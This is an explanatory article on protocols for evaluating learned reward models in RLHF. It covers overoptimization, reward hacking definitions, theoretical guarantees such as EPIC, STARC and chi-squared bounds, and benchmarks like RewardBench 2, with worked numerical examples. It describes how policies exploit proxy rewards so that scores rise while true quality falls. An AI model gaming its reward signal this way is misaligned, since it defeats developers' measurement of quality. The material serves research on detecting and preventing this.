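# Evaluation protocols for learned reward proxies: frozen reward models, distribution shift and tracking real quality during training

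## What a learned reward is and how its score can part from real quality

In reinforcement learning, a system produces a behaviour, receives a number called the reward, and changes so that behaviours with higher rewards become more frequent. In a video game or a simulated robot task, a programmer can write a rule that computes the reward. Nobody can write such a rule for how good a summary or how helpful an answer is. Developers therefore collect judgements from people or other AI models and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Its score for a response then serves as the reward.

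The system being trained is called the policy. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The reward model's score is called the proxy reward because it stands in for the true reward, which is what the developers want and can compute exactly only in games and simulations. When the judges are human, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF and related methods as central to how developers steer large language models.

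A proxy reward can rise because the responses have become better or because the policy has moved toward responses that the reward model overrates. Evaluation protocols for learned rewards are experimental designs for telling these two causes apart.

### Fitting a score to pairwise judgements

Developers usually ask judges for comparisons, not grades. A judge sees a prompt with two responses, A and B, and picks one. The reward model is typically a language model with an extra output that produces a single number, so it gives the responses scores r(A) and r(B). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference between the scores into a probability:

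P(judge prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)) / β))

Here β is a noise scale, as in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026). The larger β is, the less a given difference in score affects the judge's choice. With β = 1, equal scores give a probability of 0.50, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of three points gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the judges' choices. If judges picked A over B three times out of four, the best-fitting difference at β = 1 is ln 3, or about 1.1 points.

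The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding five points to every score changes none of its predictions. An average reward of 2.3 therefore means nothing by itself, and raw scores from two reward models can't be meaningfully compared. To address this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted each reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero.

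The formula also fits what judges chose, which may differ from what is good. If judges tend to prefer answers with a confident tone or tidy formatting, those features raise the score regardless of the content's quality. The comparisons cover only responses the judges saw, so the score for any response unlike those is an extrapolation.

### Training a policy on the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The adjusted policy then responds to the next batch, and the cycle repeats. Unchecked, this process can move the policy far from its starting point, so developers usually penalize that distance.

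The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence). Take the responses that the trained policy produces, divide each one's present probability by its probability under the starting policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero. A policy that always gives one particular response, which the starting policy gave one time in fifty, has a KL divergence of ln 50, about 3.9. The training objective is then:

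maximize (average proxy reward) − λ × (KL divergence from the starting policy)

When λ is small, the policy is penalized only lightly for moving away from its starting point. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Joshua Gans (2026) treats the second term as an adjustment cost and shows that the ideal trained policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/λ), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. As λ shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the response with the highest proxy reward. Aouad and colleagues express the same trade-off as a fixed limit on KL divergence.

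Best-of-n sampling uses the same score without changing the policy. It draws n responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Gao and colleagues compute its KL divergence from the policy as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.64 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists this formula as an upper limit, which is what it is. In worked cases in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), the exact divergence levels off as n grows, because once the top-scoring response turns up in nearly every batch, further draws change almost nothing.

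Within a single optimization method, KL divergence ranks runs well by how hard they have optimized. Gao and colleagues advise against using it to compare methods, because in their experiments reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect.

### A worked example with three responses

Gans gives an example in which a prompt has three possible responses. The starting policy gives them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true values, which can be read as the chance that a user would find each acceptable, are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward puts 60% weight on true value and 40% on a spurious feature, on which the responses score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The proxy rewards are therefore 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the rare third response has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true value.

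This looks like a good reward model on the starting policy's own output. Gans notes that proxy and true value vary together there, and the correlation works out to 0.88. The proxy correctly ranks 92% of pairs of different responses drawn from the starting policy, because nearly all such pairs consist of the first response and the second.

Gans carries the example through for reinforcement learning. Best-of-n takes only a little arithmetic:

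- The system returns the third response whenever it appears among the n draws, which has probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.
- It returns the second only if all n draws are the second, with probability 0.49ⁿ.
- It returns the first in all other cases, with probability 0.98ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

For n = 4 these come to 0.0776, 0.0576 and 0.8647. The average true value is 0.8647 × 0.9 + 0.0576 × 0.6 + 0.0776 × 0.4 = 0.844. Putting the proxy values in place of the true ones gives 0.613. The same steps for other values of n give this table:

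| n | Chance of first response | Chance of second | Chance of third | Average proxy reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 | 0.020 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 0.865 | 0.058 | 0.078 | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 0.724 | 0.000 | 0.276 | 0.626 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 0.274 | 0.000 | 0.726 | 0.635 | 0.537 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At small n, selecting by the proxy improves quality by discarding the mediocre second response. By n = 4 that response is almost never selected, and the proxy reward can rise further only by replacing the first response with the third. Each replacement raises the proxy reward by 0.02 but lowers true value by 0.5. Quality therefore peaks at n = 4, and from n = 19 onward it is worse than with no selection.

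Reinforcement learning follows the same path. The ideal policy has an average true value of 0.861 at λ = 0.03 and 0.555 at λ = 0.005. Gans shows that this value falls toward 0.4 as λ approaches 0.

Gans chose these numbers to illustrate a point, so we can't tell from them how often real reward models behave this way. But Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and then fall in experiments where a larger reward model stood in for real quality.

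### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Researchers use "reward hacking" in several senses, the narrowest of which concerns a single training update. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) defines an update as inducing reward hacking if it raises the policy's expected return under the observed training reward while lowering its expected return under the intended one. (Expected return is the total reward a policy collects on average.) An update that lowers both returns is bad but isn't reward hacking. If one treats the move from n = 4 to n = 16 in the table as an update, it meets this definition, since the proxy rises from 0.613 to 0.626 and true value drops from 0.844 to 0.762.

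One might object that 0.762 is still better than the starting policy's 0.743, so little harm has been done. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) is closer to this view. It argues that a definition of reward hacking should cover only proxies that were reasonable to begin with, and should set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. In the version restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy must correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns less true reward than the reference policy. Gans's proxy is hackable by this test, because the policy that maximizes it earns a true reward of 0.4, but a developer who stopped at n = 16 would still be above the threshold.

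In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if there exist two policies that the functions rank in opposite orders. In their example, a robot should clean three equally important rooms but earns reward only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, although cleaning those two rooms is worth twice as much. The definition requires only that such policies exist, and whether a robot ends up neglecting the other rooms depends on how it trains.

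Overoptimization is a stage of a run. Gao and colleagues used the word for what happens when too much optimization against a learned model begins to hurt the true objective, and Aouad and colleagues define it as the regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward. In the table it begins after n = 4. A long run can contain a single update that fits the definition of reward hacking and then recover, whereas overoptimization means that true reward now tends to fall as proxy reward rises. The survey by Wang and colleagues groups both terms, with several more, as near-synonyms, but detecting reward hacking takes one measurement before the update and one after, while detecting overoptimization takes a series of measurements along the run. Overoptimization can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*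 (2024) reports it for methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, with quality measured by win rate as judged by GPT-4.

A proxy can overstate progress while real quality is still rising. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed, then true reward rises with proxy reward on average, but by a smaller amount. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward corresponds to an average gain of half a point in true reward. As proxy reward rises, the proxy-gold gap, which is the proxy reward minus an outside measure on the same scale, keeps widening, but quality never falls.

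### Prediction, improvement and transfer

People who ask whether a reward model is good may mean any of three questions, and evidence about one does little to answer the others.

- **Does the reward model predict judgements?** Researchers test this on comparisons that they kept out of its training. Gans's proxy would do well here, with 92% of pairs in the right order.
- **Does training a policy on the score improve quality?** This depends on how hard the optimization pushes as well as on the reward model. The same proxy improves matters at n = 4 and does damage at n = 64. Its few errors concern a response that is rare in the starting policy's output and common in the output of a heavily optimized one.
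- **Does the improvement hold elsewhere?** Other prompts, other users or another starting policy bring a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later.

Gans's numbers can also illustrate a shift in the starting policy. If the true values and the reward model stay the same but the policy gives the three responses with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, best-of-4 lowers true value from 0.680 to 0.597 while the average proxy reward rises from 0.568 to 0.628. In the original setting, best-of-4 raised true value from 0.743 to 0.844. A developer who had found n = 4 safe there would have had good evidence, but would be wrong in the new setting.

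### Why the proxy's own curve does not show the turn

Proxy reward is the one quantity that every training run records automatically, but a rise in it doesn't show that quality is improving. With best-of-n, the average proxy reward can only rise or stay level as n grows, whatever happens to quality, because the highest score among n + 1 draws is never lower than the highest among the first n. Reinforcement learning is noisier, and its proxy curve may dip, but the whole procedure is designed to push that curve up, so a rising curve is evidence that the optimizer works.

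Now suppose the third response is an unusually good answer with a true value of 0.95, and its probability and proxy reward are unchanged. The proxy column stays the same, but true value is now 0.754, 0.887, 0.914 and 0.936 for n = 1, 4, 16 and 64. Heavy selection now finds the best answer available, whereas before it ruined the output. Proxy reward can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can KL divergence, which depends only on the probabilities of the responses. The slowdown in the proxy curve after n = 4 isn't a warning either, because it appears in both cases.

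The two cases differ in how good the third response really is, and that information has to come from outside the reward model. Telling them apart therefore requires an external measure, meaning a measure of quality that the policy does not train on. This can be task success, fresh human judgement or an independent judge model. It helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the reward model's. Judges with the same bias toward the spurious feature would also have ranked the third response first.

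## What theory guarantees about optimizing a learned reward

External measures take time and money, so it would help to know in advance when a proxy is safe to maximize. Several theorems give conditions for this, but they cover every policy only if the proxy is almost perfect. With an imperfect proxy, the guarantees hold only while the policy stays near its starting point.

### Proxies that can never mislead

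Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if its reward can never rise while true reward falls. They considered the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, and proved that this holds in only two cases, both uninteresting. Either the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

Their cleaning robot example shows why randomness matters. Suppose all three rooms are equally valuable but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always or never cleans a given room, this proxy is unhackable, because cleaning one more room that the proxy counts always makes up for skipping the kitchen. If the robot can act randomly, the proxy is hackable. A policy that always cleans only the attic has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A policy that cleans the attic 90% of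 the time and the kitchen every time has a lower proxy reward, 0.9, but a higher true reward, 1.9.

The general proof uses the fact that a policy's expected reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, weighted by the reward for doing so. If two such sums have different relative weights, some small change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other, and a policy that can change in every direction can make that change. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The same result holds even among policies with near-maximal proxy reward, and among nearly deterministic policies.

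Language models sample their responses at random, so a learned reward model for them is almost certainly hackable in this sense, whether it is good or bad. Hackability is therefore a poor test of a reward model. Skalse and colleagues concede that the definition is strict, since it counts a behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward as a problem even though training on the proxy would rarely find one. They also show that non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist for a finite set of policies. A developer choosing among ten saved versions of a model might therefore have an unhackable proxy, but would have to measure the true quality of all ten to find out.

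### Low error with high regret

A small test error does not guarantee that a reward model is safe to optimize, because test error is an average over some set of responses and optimization changes which responses matter. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) makes this objection to test sets in general, because accuracy on one distribution of data does not guarantee accuracy on the distribution that the optimized policy produces.

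Gans's three responses show how large the mismatch can be. Harm is usually measured by regret, the difference in true reward between the best available policy and the one chosen. Maximizing Gans's proxy yields a true value of 0.4 when 0.9 was possible. That regret of 0.5 is the largest any policy could have there. If the bad third response is made ten times rarer, so that the starting probabilities are 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002, the share of pairs that the proxy ranks correctly rises from 92% to 99.2%, but the regret of the policy that maximizes the proxy is still 0.5. For any required test accuracy below 100%, the third response can be made rare enough for the proxy to meet the requirement while the regret stays the same.

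Rarity does help if optimization is limited. Best-of-n now needs 180 draws, instead of 19, before the average true value falls below that of the starting policy. So accuracy on the starting policy's responses can support a claim about mild optimization, but not about maximizing the score.

### Comparing two reward functions directly

One could evaluate a learned reward without a test set by training a policy on it and measuring the policy's true reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good reward function looks bad under this method if training fails, and a bad one can look good if training succeeds. For example, if a user prefers A to B to C but the learned reward ranks A above C above B, the agent still goes to A. The mistake appears only when A is no longer reachable and the agent goes to C instead of B.

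They proposed measuring the distance between two reward functions without training anything. Their measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes differences that can't affect the best policy, such as bonuses that cancel out over a run. For a system that gives a single response to each prompt, this amounts to subtracting each prompt's average reward. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of situations and actions, the coverage distribution, and computes

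distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

Identical rewards are at distance 0, opposite rewards at distance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 gives 0.22.

Gleave and colleagues proved that regret is at most a constant times this distance. The constant includes a factor K, which must be large enough that no event is more than K times as likely under the best policy for either reward as under the coverage distribution. In Gans's example, the policy that maximizes the proxy always gives a response that the starting policy gives one time in fifty, so K is 50 if the starting policy is the coverage distribution. In the variant with the rarer response, K is 500. The guarantee weakens as the optimized policy shifts toward responses that are rare in the coverage distribution.

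An experiment in a simulated maze demonstrates this. Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage, which equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it pays more than the real goal does. They measured its distance from the true reward on three sets of behaviour, then trained new policies on it and on two learned rewards:

| Reward used in training | Distance × 1,000, random behaviour | Distance × 1,000, expert behaviour | Distance × 1,000, mixture | True return of trained policy |
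|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 |
| Learned from reward labels | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 |
| Learned from comparisons | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 |
| Mirage | 17.0 | 0.05 | 397 | −30.4 |

Mirage looks better than either learned reward on random or expert behaviour, and on expert behaviour it is indistinguishable from the true reward. Only the mixture of the two, which gets round the wall and then wanders, visits the spot where Mirage is wrong, and does so often enough to reveal the error. Gleave and colleagues planted that error themselves, but a developer with an unknown error can't be sure that any particular mixture reaches it.

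The STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison) give a stronger guarantee than EPIC. EPIC's bound on regret scales with the overall size of the rewards, which can be large even where all policies earn nearly the same, while STARC's scales with the difference between the best and worst achievable returns. STARC achieves this by using information about how the environment responds to actions and removing every difference between rewards that leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low worst-case regret, and that any other distance with this property is equivalent to STARC up to constant factors. Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions from small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC metric and 0.778 for EPIC.

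The guarantee is hard to use in practice. Both distances require a second reward function for comparison, and the true one is usually unavailable. In larger environments, researchers must also estimate the distance from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with an equivalent version of itself. The correct distance was 0, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimated distance to the exactly opposite reward was 1.71. The estimates put the four comparison rewards in the right order but were too inaccurate to use in a regret bound.

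### A guarantee that depends on distance travelled

*Correlated Proxies* defines hacking relative to the starting policy. This definition is less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes, and it allows for a positive result.

Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the starting policy's own behaviour, and measure gains in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The theorem is:

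true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of each output's new probability divided by its starting probability, minus one. If the new policy always gives a response that the starting policy gave one time in fifty, χ² is 49, while the KL divergence is 3.9 nats. The theorem assumes that the new policy gives only outputs that the starting policy could also give.

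With r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the square root is 0.436 at χ² = 1, so the true gain is at least (1 − 0.436)/0.9, or 0.63. At χ² = 6 the square root is 1.068 and the bound is −0.08, so true reward may have fallen. The bound stops guaranteeing an improvement at a χ² of about 5.3. A proxy gain of one standard deviation requires a χ² of at least 1, and at exactly 1 the true gain is 0.9, so the bound of 0.63 is loose there.

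Gans's example, with r = 0.88, shows the bound at work on best-of-n:

| n | χ² | Proxy gain (standard deviations) | Guaranteed average true value | Actual average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.821 | 0.844 |
| 16 | 3.88 | 1.05 | 0.762 | 0.762 |
| 64 | 25.5 | 1.17 | 0.522 | 0.537 |

Quality starts at 0.743 and drops below that value at n = 19, the same point at which the bound stops guaranteeing an improvement. The bound is this tight because the proxy's error lies in the outputs that selection favors. If the error were elsewhere, quality would be higher than the bound.

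The formula is attractive to developers because only r requires judgements of real quality, and only on the starting policy's outputs. The other terms can be computed from the proxy and the probabilities. But r is estimated from a sample. A judge who grades 100 outputs from Gans's starting policy has a 13% chance of never seeing the third response, and an 82% chance in the variant where that response is rarer. If the judge sees only the first two responses, the estimated correlation is exactly 1, so the penalty term is zero and the formula guarantees improvement at any distance.

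*Correlated Proxies* identifies two further limits. First, it constructs cases where a better policy exists but no policy makes the bound positive, so a negative value doesn't show harm. Second, for tasks with many steps, the divergence must cover the situations a policy reaches as well as its choices in each one. A controller that gives diabetic patients slightly less insulin at every step than the starting policy makes similar choices, yet drives glucose far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that penalizing only divergence in choices, as ordinary RLHF does, can't guarantee improvement in general. For a chatbot that gives one response, the two divergences are the same.

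Their experiments are consistent with this. In the glucose simulator, the true reward (in thousands) was −72.6 for the starting policy and −599.0 after training on the proxy without a penalty. The usual KL penalty gave −73.4, no better than the start, and a χ² penalty on situations and choices gave −47.6. In the language-model experiment, where a larger reward model served as the true reward, the starting policy scored 16.37, the KL penalty gave 16.81 and the χ² penalty gave 16.94. Each method's result is for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer without access to the true reward would have to choose that strength some other way.

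### One proxy under three optimizers

The χ² bound is the same for all policies at the same distance, whatever method produced them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through a model small enough to compute exactly, in which the method changes the outcome. It has five possible outputs, a to e, with starting probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005 and true rewards 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. Proxy A overrates the two rarest outputs, d and e, scoring them 0.92 and 1.00. Proxy B overrates the most common output, a, scoring it 0.90.

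Three formulas stand in for three ways of optimizing. The stand-in for changing a model's weights can shift probability freely among the outputs, with a cost on KL divergence that shrinks as pressure rises. Selection is best-of-n, up to n = 4,096. The stand-in for rewriting a prompt can shift probability only along one fixed direction, and only up to a set budget. The table gives the true reward at the end of each method's range, from a starting value of 0.309:

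| Proxy | Correlation with true reward at the start | Weights | Selection | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.398 | 0.100 | 0.603 |
| B | −0.43 | 0.095 | 0.000 | 0.042 |

Optimizing proxy B lowers true reward under every method. A check on the starting policy's outputs would have caught this, since proxy B correlates negatively with true reward there. Proxy A easily passes that check, but the effect of optimizing it depends on the method. Prompt rewriting nearly doubles true reward. Selection raises it to 0.680 at n = 8, but from n = 87 onward it is below the starting value. Changing the weights raises true reward to about 0.666 before it falls to 0.398, which is overoptimization but still an improvement on the starting value.

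Prompts look safe with proxy A only because their budget is small. Doubling it, from 2 to 4 in Wahi's units, lowers the true reward to 0.398 as well. Wahi invented the five outputs, and real prompt edits needn't follow the formula, so the ranking of the three methods doesn't carry over to real systems. The example still refutes the idea that a proxy is safe or unsafe in itself, because one counterexample is enough.

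Distance from the starting policy doesn't determine the size of the proxy-gold gap either. Wahi gives an example in which one set of policies reaches a KL divergence of 0.280 and another only 0.013, but the second contains the larger gap because it moves directly toward the overrated output. Wahi also shows that the gap can grow by at most the range of the proxy's errors times the square root of half the KL divergence. At a KL divergence of 0.64, the maximum for best-of-4, the gap could grow by up to 0.56 times that range, so the bound is too loose to be reassuring.

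A test of a proxy therefore has to fix the optimizer and its budget, and measure error on the outputs that optimizer produces. In the rarer version of Gans's example, a judge grading 100 ordinary responses will probably never see the bad one, but it appears about 86 times in 100 best-of-1,000 outputs.

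## Scoring reward models on held-out comparisons without training a policy

Developers rarely test a reward model that strictly before it is used. More often, they score it on a fixed set of comparisons held out from training, with no policy involved.

### How the test works

Each item in a held-out comparison set consists of a prompt and two responses that people or a trusted model have already ranked. The reward model scores both responses, and the item counts as correct if the better response gets the higher score. Pairwise accuracy is the share of correct items, so random scores give 50%. Only the order of the scores matters, so a better response that scores 2.1 against 2.0 counts as much as one that scores 9 against −9.

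Scoring held-out comparisons takes less work than any other test of a reward model. It requires one pass over each response, and the same ranked pairs can be reused for every new reward model. Testing by training requires a full run for each reward model, and then someone has to judge what the trained policy writes. The precision of the accuracy estimate depends on the number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about three points, so a set of that size can't reliably separate two reward models that are one point apart.

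### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of this test, with 1,865 prompts, most of which have one right answer and three wrong ones. For those prompts, the reward model has to score the right answer highest, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that real users asked AI models.

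The prompts fall into six domains, and the final score is the plain average of the six domain scores:

- **Factuality.** Two language models must agree on whether each answer is accurate.
- **Precise instruction following.** A program checks whether the answer obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u.
- **Maths.** The researchers checked every item by hand.
- **Safety.** The right answer is usually a refusal. One prompt requests a guide to building a tattoo gun at home, and the three wrong answers provide it. Some users would disagree, so accuracy here partly measures agreement with the benchmark's makers.
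- **Focus.** The wrong answers respond to a slightly different question.
- **Ties.** Prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow" have several right answers. A reward model does well if it scores all of them above all the wrong ones, by a margin larger than the spread among the right ones.

The best reward model in their results averaged 84.1% but scored 66.3% on precise instruction following. That domain has 160 prompts, so the margin of error is about seven points, yet the domain makes up a sixth of the final score.

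Malik and colleagues then checked whether the benchmark predicts results in use. For best-of-n, one language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each of 113 reward models scored the responses, and the researchers graded the one it scored highest for each prompt. Across the reward models, the average grade correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87. A close match is plausible because both tasks require the reward model to score a good response above several others. The 113 reward models also covered a wide range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation. The result is therefore better evidence that the benchmark separates good reward models from poor ones than that it can rank two good ones.

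### Reinforcement learning and model lineage

The benchmark predicted much less about reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that had learned from example answers but not yet from comparisons. This starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

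Poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models with benchmark accuracy from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the 60.3 scored by a model trained directly on the same kind of comparisons.

Several reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored even higher but did worse when used to train the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Meta developed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the Allen Institute for AI developed Tulu 3 8B SFT separately from the same base model. With the same training data, the best reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8 on the benchmark and the best built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 68.2. Yet the Llama-based reward models often failed to improve the Tulu policy, and a weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. Quality also dropped when the reward model was trained on prompts unlike those in the PPO run.

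Across these 17 reward models, RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with four other benchmark scores. Like RewardBench 2, other benchmarks predicted best-of-n results well and reinforcement learning results badly.

Malik and colleagues do not establish why lineage matters. All 17 reward models split text into the same units as the policy, so the experiment leaves out reward models from unrelated families. Each result is for the policy's best checkpoint (saved version), so a policy that improved and then declined would look the same as one that held steady. Malik and colleagues advise applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model instead of downloading the reward model.

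### Why the spread of scores matters

Accuracy can fail to predict training results partly because reinforcement learning uses the size of score differences, which accuracy ignores. Training raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's average and lowers the probability of those below it, and larger differences from the average produce larger changes. If all the responses the policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, the scores provide almost no training signal.

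Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance. For a given prompt, reward variance is the average squared difference between each response's score and the mean score, over responses sampled from the policy.

In a small example, a policy gives three responses with equal probability, and their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A fourth response, which the policy almost never writes, is gibberish worth 0. A "flat" reward model scores the four responses 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0, which is the correct order. An "uneven" one scores them 1.0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0, which reverses the second and third. Both use the full range from 0 to 1, but the flat one uses almost all of it to separate gibberish from the other responses.

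| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance | True value with best-of-4 | True value after 10 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 100% | 0.00007 | 0.838 | 0.650 |
| Uneven | 67% | 0.107 | 0.804 | 0.876 |

The starting policy's average true value is 0.633. The policy computes its probabilities from one adjustable number per response, called a logit, and each training step adds 3 × (the response's probability) × (its score − the average score) to that logit. The flat reward model does better in best-of-4 because best-of-4 uses only the order of the scores. Training on the uneven reward model raises the policy's average true value most of the way to the maximum of 0.9, while training on the flat one barely changes it.

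With enough steps, both would approach 0.9. Stretching the flat scores would also fix the problem here, because their tiny differences are exactly right, but in a real reward model it would also magnify the errors.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance a thousandfold makes the lower bound on that time ten times larger. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with an almost completely inaccurate one. The inaccurate model leads to faster training because it scores a single good response far above all others. This second proof assumes exact gradients and a policy with a separate parameter for every response, and it shows only that such cases exist.

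Their experiments make the effect more credible. They used a published reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth and trained five reward models on its rankings. They also made a squeezed version of ArmoRM that kept the order of its scores but shrank the differences between them. On a common scale, the squeezed version had a reward variance of 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. It was perfectly accurate, but a 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved much more slowly with it than with the less accurate reward models.

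After one pass through the training prompts, the policy's gain in ArmoRM score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The negative correlation may not hold generally, because it comes from a handful of reward models, including one designed to be accurate but ineffective. The researchers note that other sets of reward models can give a different relationship. With longer training, policies trained on a learned reward stopped improving sooner than one trained on ArmoRM itself, and could get worse. Policies trained with accurate reward models typically reached a given quality with less KL divergence.

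### Measuring accuracy on the policy's own responses

The five reward models differed in where their training pairs came from. Some pairs were the policy's own responses and the rest came from a public dataset of other models' responses. The two extremes were:

| Training pairs | Accuracy on the public dataset | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the public dataset | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
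| All from the policy | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |

A conventional benchmark resembles the public dataset and would score the first reward model 13 points higher. But Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this profile guide training poorly and tend to cause reward hacking. During training, a reward model scores only the policy's responses, so its accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading.

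The remedy is to sample pairs of responses from the policy, on the prompts it will train on, and have someone rank them. This requires new judgements for every policy, and the results apply only to the policy at the start of training, because its responses change as it trains.

The best choice of reward model also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the reward model that raised the ArmoRM score most varied between policies. The reward model with the lowest score on the original RewardBench, 65.4, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy reward. That rise did not bring a higher ArmoRM score because the reward model was inaccurate, so high reward variance is useful only if the rewards are roughly right.

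### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular user wants. Each of its 2,830 items pairs a response that meets one user's specific criteria with one designed to avoid them. Human raters gave both kinds high marks for general quality. The best model tested, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 75.9% in its best domain.

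They then used six reward models for best-of-16 sampling and for PPO on a very small policy with half a billion parameters. A judge model graded how well the results met each user's criteria. The starting policy averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy (average of three domains) | Grade with best-of-16 | Grade after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
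| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The best reward model also scored highest on the benchmark. But the one that scored barely above chance came second in both best-of-16 and PPO, and two with accuracies of about 66% left the policy worse than it started. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and downstream performance (Spearman's ρ, which is 1 for identical orderings and about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier personalized benchmarks had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

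The data from Ma and colleagues don't support their conclusion that accuracy on their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. With only six reward models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level. They point out that each accuracy is based on about 1,000 pairs per domain, but this makes the individual accuracies precise without increasing the number of reward models compared. The judge model agreed with human raters on 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs, but those responses came from Gemini-3-Flash, so the check does not cover the output of a tiny policy after PPO with no KL penalty.

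### The reversal for reasoning reward models

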